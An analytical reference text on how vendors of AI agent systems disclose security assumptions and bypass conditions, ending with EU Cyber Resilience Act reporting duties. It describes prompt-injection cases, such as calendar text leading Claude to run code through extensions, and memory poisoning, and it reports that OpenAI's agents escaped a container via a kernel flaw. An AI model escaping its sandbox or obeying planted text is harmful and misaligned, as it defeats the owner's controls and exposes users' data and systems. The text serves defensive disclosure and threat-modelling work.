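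### Assumptions in a Common Criteria evaluation

Common Criteria is an international standard under which independent laboratories evaluate security products. The vendor writes a document called a security target, which defines the product, the threats it faces and the protection the vendor claims it provides. It also lists assumptions about the product's surroundings, for example that administrators follow the manual or that the server is in a locked room. If an assumption is false, the product may not provide all of the claimed protection.

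Under the standard, a vendor may make assumptions about the product's environment but not about the product's own behaviour. For each assumption, the vendor must also set a matching objective for the environment, which gives the buyer a list of things to arrange.

This rule would treat two of SecureClaw's conditions differently. The first is that only the executor can reach the mail service. This depends partly on the company's network, so the owner has to arrange it. The second is that the record of used approvals survives a crash. This is a condition on the executor, so a vendor would have to claim it as a feature and let the laboratory examine it, rather than just assume it. Ma and Schmid put both conditions in the same row of their table, so a reader has to work out who is responsible for each.

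A vendor could still pass the evaluation by assuming that no attacker can reach the product, then advertise a certificate that means little on the open internet. The certificate helps buyers only if they also read the assumptions behind it.

### What product documentation admits

Anthropic's deployment guide has good examples of specific warnings. It rates gVisor and virtual machines as "Excellent (with correct setup)" and ordinary containers as "Setup dependent". For Anthropic's own sandbox tool, it warns that sandboxed programs share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw "could theoretically enable escape". It recommends gVisor or a virtual machine for owners who need more isolation. Readers learn which layer the sandbox depends on and what they can use instead. The word "theoretically" now looks too mild, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a container through a kernel flaw in July 2026.

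Anthropic also distinguishes between asking permission and confining a program. In its default mode, Claude Code asks before running a command that it recognises as deleting the working directory or another critical path. Anthropic calls this "a permission gate, not a sandbox" and tells owners to use file system controls if they want to limit what the agent can write.

OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026) describes its protection as "not a perfect security boundary". McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, calls OpenClaw's documentation "notably honest" for this sentence. The sentence is honest, but an owner can't do much with it because it doesn't identify what gets through. The same page contains two facts that are more useful: the sandbox is optional, and OpenClaw's gateway stays on the host even when the sandbox is on. McKerchar first advises checking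 whether the sandbox is on, because most agent products leave sandboxing off by default.

NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* accounts for owners changing settings after installation, which a general warning does not. For each control in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's system for confining agents, it lists the default, what the owner can change, the risk of relaxing the control and a recommendation. For example, if the owner approves an agent's request to contact an unlisted site, the permission lasts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox, even if the owner meant to allow a single request. This format suits settings, but it doesn't cover what protection remains if an attacker takes over the gateway that enforces those settings.

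Quarry Systems' *Threat model* gives an "honest limit" for every defence in Pangolin Scale, a small project that runs agents in containers and keeps an audit log. For example, the software removes secrets from its logs by matching the exact text, so an encoded secret stays in the logs. Quarry Systems lists kernel escapes as outside its defences and says it hasn't built a filter for outgoing traffic.

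Pangolin Scale also changes its claim to match the configuration. A log counts as "tamper-evident" only if it has a verified signature and a copy of its summary hash in storage that even the account's administrator can't alter. With the default settings, it counts only as "tamper-detecting". A separate program checks each log and prints which term applies, so the owner doesn't have to compare the settings with the documentation. Quarry Systems is describing its own product, however, and calls its current signing arrangement "demo-grade". Other designs could also report their claims this way. For example, SecureClaw's gateway could report at start-up that it shares a host with the runtime and that a host compromise would void its guarantees.

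### A disclosure table for the invoice agent

The table below is this reference's synthesis; Ma and Schmid did not publish it. It assumes that only the named component has failed and that, unless the row states otherwise, trusted components run on separate machines. It also assumes that the policy engine or policy servers, the executor and the network keep logs that the attacker can't edit.

| Component | Attacker's power | Guarantee lost | Residual guarantee | How the owner would notice | Operator's duty |
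|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Reads documents passing through, and writes false requests | Secrecy of those documents, and the match between Alice's wishes and the approved request | Rules on recipients and amounts, if the policy engine computes the digest itself and the gateway can't edit the policy | Emails in the executor's log that Alice never requested, or odd traffic from the gateway | Disconnect it, replace its credentials, and tell people whose documents it handled |
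| Executor | Sends or pays whatever its accounts allow, and reads the documents involved | All control over actions, and secrecy of those documents | Limits that the bank or mail provider enforces | Payments or emails with no matching approval in the policy engine's log | Suspend its accounts, replace the approval keys, and dispute payments |
| One policy server, malicious | Falsifies its share of a decision, or blocks decisions | Authorisation, and the proof of privacy | Each approval still works once, for one exact request | Decisions that differ when an auditor reruns the requests on a clean copy of the policy | Refuse all actions until a clean server replaces it, and review past decisions |
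| Both policy servers, pooling what they see | Reads requests, including old ones from saved logs | Privacy of requests | Authorisation, while both servers compute correctly | Probably not at all, because every decision is still correct | Choose independent operators, limit how long they keep logs, and treat past requests as exposed if either operator admits sharing |
| Both policy servers, malicious | Reads requests and approves forbidden ones | Privacy and authorisation | Each approval still works once, for one exact request | The same audit on a clean copy of the policy | Stop all actions, replace both servers, and review past decisions |
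| Sandbox, with trusted components elsewhere | Controls the agent's machine | The agent's availability, and secrecy of the summaries it has read | No email without an approval, and the full invoice stays hidden | Refused connections in the network's log, or refused requests in the executor's | Rebuild the machine, and cancel its sessions, reference IDs and credentials |
| Host, with everything on it | Reads and changes every component | Every guarantee that the host enforces | Outside limits, and copies of logs kept elsewhere | Records at the bank, the mail provider or an outside log service | Disconnect it, replace every key, and treat all its documents as exposed |

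An owner can use the table to find gaps before anything fails. There is a gap wherever the "how the owner would notice" column depends on a log that nobody keeps. Pooling has no technical remedy of this kind, so the owner has to decide in advance whether to trust the operators.

The designer and the operator each know only part of the information required for the table. The designer knows which guarantees depend on the executor, but not which bank account it uses or who can suspend it at night. The designer can therefore publish the first four columns, and the operator has to complete the rest.

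Two failures together can do more damage than their separate rows show. An attacker who controls both the gateway and a single policy engine can write any request and approve it, so even the rule about company addresses no longer holds.

### When a vendor calls a bypass out of scope

In February 2026, the security company LayerX reported a weakness in Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's desktop app to other programs. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a failure to separate low-risk tools from high-risk ones. Claude could act on text from a calendar by running code through another extension, without the user's knowledge or consent. The extensions run with the user's full privileges and no sandbox. LayerX counted more than 10,000 affected users and rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard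 severity scale.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company said that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" and that it had designed the integration as a local development tool.

Anthropic had responded differently to an earlier report about the same product. In July 2025, Koi Security reported that three of Anthropic's own extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, were vulnerable to prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*, Anthropic's bug programme verified the flaws as high severity, at 8.9 on the same scale.

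The difference is probably that Koi found faults in particular extensions that Anthropic supplied, whereas in LayerX's case every extension could work as its developer intended and the danger came from combining them. That makes the problem harder to fix but no less serious for the user.

Vendors have reasonable grounds for limiting scope. They can't remove the ability to run local code from a program that needs it, or patch every unwise combination of tools that a user installs. Without a limit, maintainers would also spend time on reports that a model did something foolish when asked. Researchers who sell security products benefit from alarming findings, and a CVSS score of 10 measures how severe an attack would be, not how likely it is.

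Researchers also have a good case, because users never agreed to the threat model and few would guess that a calendar entry can lead to running code on their computers. Users install agents to combine tools, so the dangerous combination is part of normal use. Google gave two of Pillar's sandbox escapes a lower rating because the user had to trust a planted repository, which raises the same problem.

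Published rules must be precise to be useful. OpenClaw's maintainers require a vulnerability report to show that someone got past a boundary, for instance by loading a plugin without authentication or evading the sandbox, a path check or a list of permitted actions. They trust installed plugins as much as any other code on the gateway's host and count them as part of the trusted computing base. A malicious plugin that steals files is therefore not a vulnerability under their rules, although it would seriously harm its user. This disclosure is clear, but it helps users only if they read it before installing a plugin.

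One version of OpenClaw's policy puts all prompt injection attacks out of scope, while another excludes only those that don't get past a policy, authentication or sandbox boundary. The narrower exclusion is better because the broad one would let a maintainer dismiss a sandbox escape that started with planted text, even though the sandbox is there partly to contain an agent that follows such text.

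The second version also excludes reports of attacks that require write access to trusted local files, including the agent's memory. That makes sense when an attacker would have to break into the computer to edit those files. But agents write to their own memory, so planted text might get there without a break-in, and it's unclear from the wording whether the exclusion covers that case. McKerchar describes a poisoned memory entry as a backdoor that loads in every session, and recommends treating each write to memory as a security event.

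People are already attempting attacks with planted text. McKerchar cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% increase in malicious attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. He also acknowledges that the best-known attacks are still research demonstrations, so the increase doesn't measure how much harm these attempts cause.

OpenClaw and Quarry Systems differ on which attacks are in scope. OpenClaw accepts reports of sandbox escapes, while Quarry Systems excludes escapes through a new flaw in the kernel or container software. OpenClaw treats anyone who can edit its configuration as a trusted operator, but Quarry Systems counts an operator who rewrites the log as an adversary, unless that operator also holds the signing key. An owner therefore can't infer from the word "sandbox" what a project will fix.

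When a vendor replies that a bypass is out of scope, it confirms that the product's guarantee has a condition. The vendor may decline to treat the bypass as a vulnerability, but it should then state the condition in the documentation that users see before they install the product. In the LayerX case, the documentation could warn that text in a calendar may lead Claude to run programs on the computer if the user installs both kinds of extension. Users could then avoid installing them together or accept the risk knowingly. An exclusion is also more credible if users could read it beforehand than if it first appears in reply to a report.

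### How much to publish, and when

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately, the developer prepares a fix, and the two agree on a publication date. Finders often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so the developer can't delay indefinitely. OpenClaw has no budget for rewards but asks people to report this way so its maintainers can fix problems quickly.

Assumptions don't need this delay. Attackers can already guess that a gateway sees documents and an executor holds passwords, so a table of bypass conditions gives them little help in choosing targets. The owner is probably less aware of which guarantees depend on these components. The table for the invoice agent could be public, but deployment details such as the names of its machines, its payment limits and the gaps in its logs should stay private.

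System owners need to know which versions a vulnerability affects, which guarantee fails and under what conditions, how to fix or mitigate the problem, and how to look for past attacks. They usually don't need a working exploit for this. Publishing one helps other researchers check the claim, but it also saves attackers work. OpenAI's agents adapted a published exploit in their kernel escape, so automated attackers can now use such exploits too.

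Once a fix is public, withholding a description of the flaw doesn't protect owners for long, because others can work out the flaw from the fix, as Suwansathit and colleagues did for OpenClaw. Developers of open-source software should therefore publish a clear warning with the fix, so that busy owners don't miss a flaw that attentive attackers can find.

Flaws that several products share, such as the local-service fault that Pillar found in three coding agents, need wider coordination. If one vendor publishes its fix first, attackers can try the same weakness on the other products.

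The schedule doesn't work when there will be no fix. After Anthropic declined to change the extensions, LayerX had no patch to wait for, and users could protect themselves only if they knew about the problem. Publishing was justified, but it didn't require instructions for carrying out the attack.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), and the Act applies in general from 11 December 2027 (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026).

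Manufacturers must now report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware;
- a full notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

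Manufacturers submit these reports through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency must protect the information it receives. A manufacturer can therefore meet the 24-hour deadline without publishing technical details before it has a fix.

According to TechTarget, the duty covers only flaws that attackers have used in a real attack, which excludes ordinary bugs and flaws that the manufacturer patched before anyone exploited them. LayerX's finding would not qualify on a researcher's demonstration alone, and neither would the rows in SecureClaw's table. If a criminal used the weakness that LayerX reported, the duty might apply even if Anthropic considered the weakness outside its threat model, because the Act's definition of a vulnerability doesn't depend on what the manufacturer chose to defend against.

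Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for exploited flaws, and reporting is not retroactive, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The time limit for reporting starts when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation, whether from its own staff, a customer or a news report. The duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. The spring attacks on LiteLLM came before the duty began, but a manufacturer that learned today of a similar attack on a gateway it sells in the EU would have 24 hours to send the first warning.

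The rules for open-source projects are less clear. The Act has a separate category for open-source stewards, organisations that support a project without selling it as a manufacturer would. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), stewards must report to the extent that they take part in development. TechTarget includes them among those with duties from 11 September 2026. However, ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes the platform as open to manufacturers and, "once applicable", to stewards, which suggests that stewards' duty starts later. Projects such as OpenClaw would need legal advice on whether they have a steward or a manufacturer at all.

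Article 14 of the Act also requires a manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident to inform the affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to limit the damage. This duty already applies. Article 14 doesn't require a company that only uses the invoice agent to report, because the company isn't the manufacturer, but data protection law or its contracts may.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also supply instructions that describe a product's security properties and any known or foreseeable circumstances of use that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring vendors to disclose bypass conditions. A vendor that recommends running the gateway and the agent on one host would probably have to warn users about the risks of that setup. Whether the vendor would also have to describe what happens when an attacker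 takes over the gateway is less certain, because regulators may not count that as a foreseeable circumstance of use.
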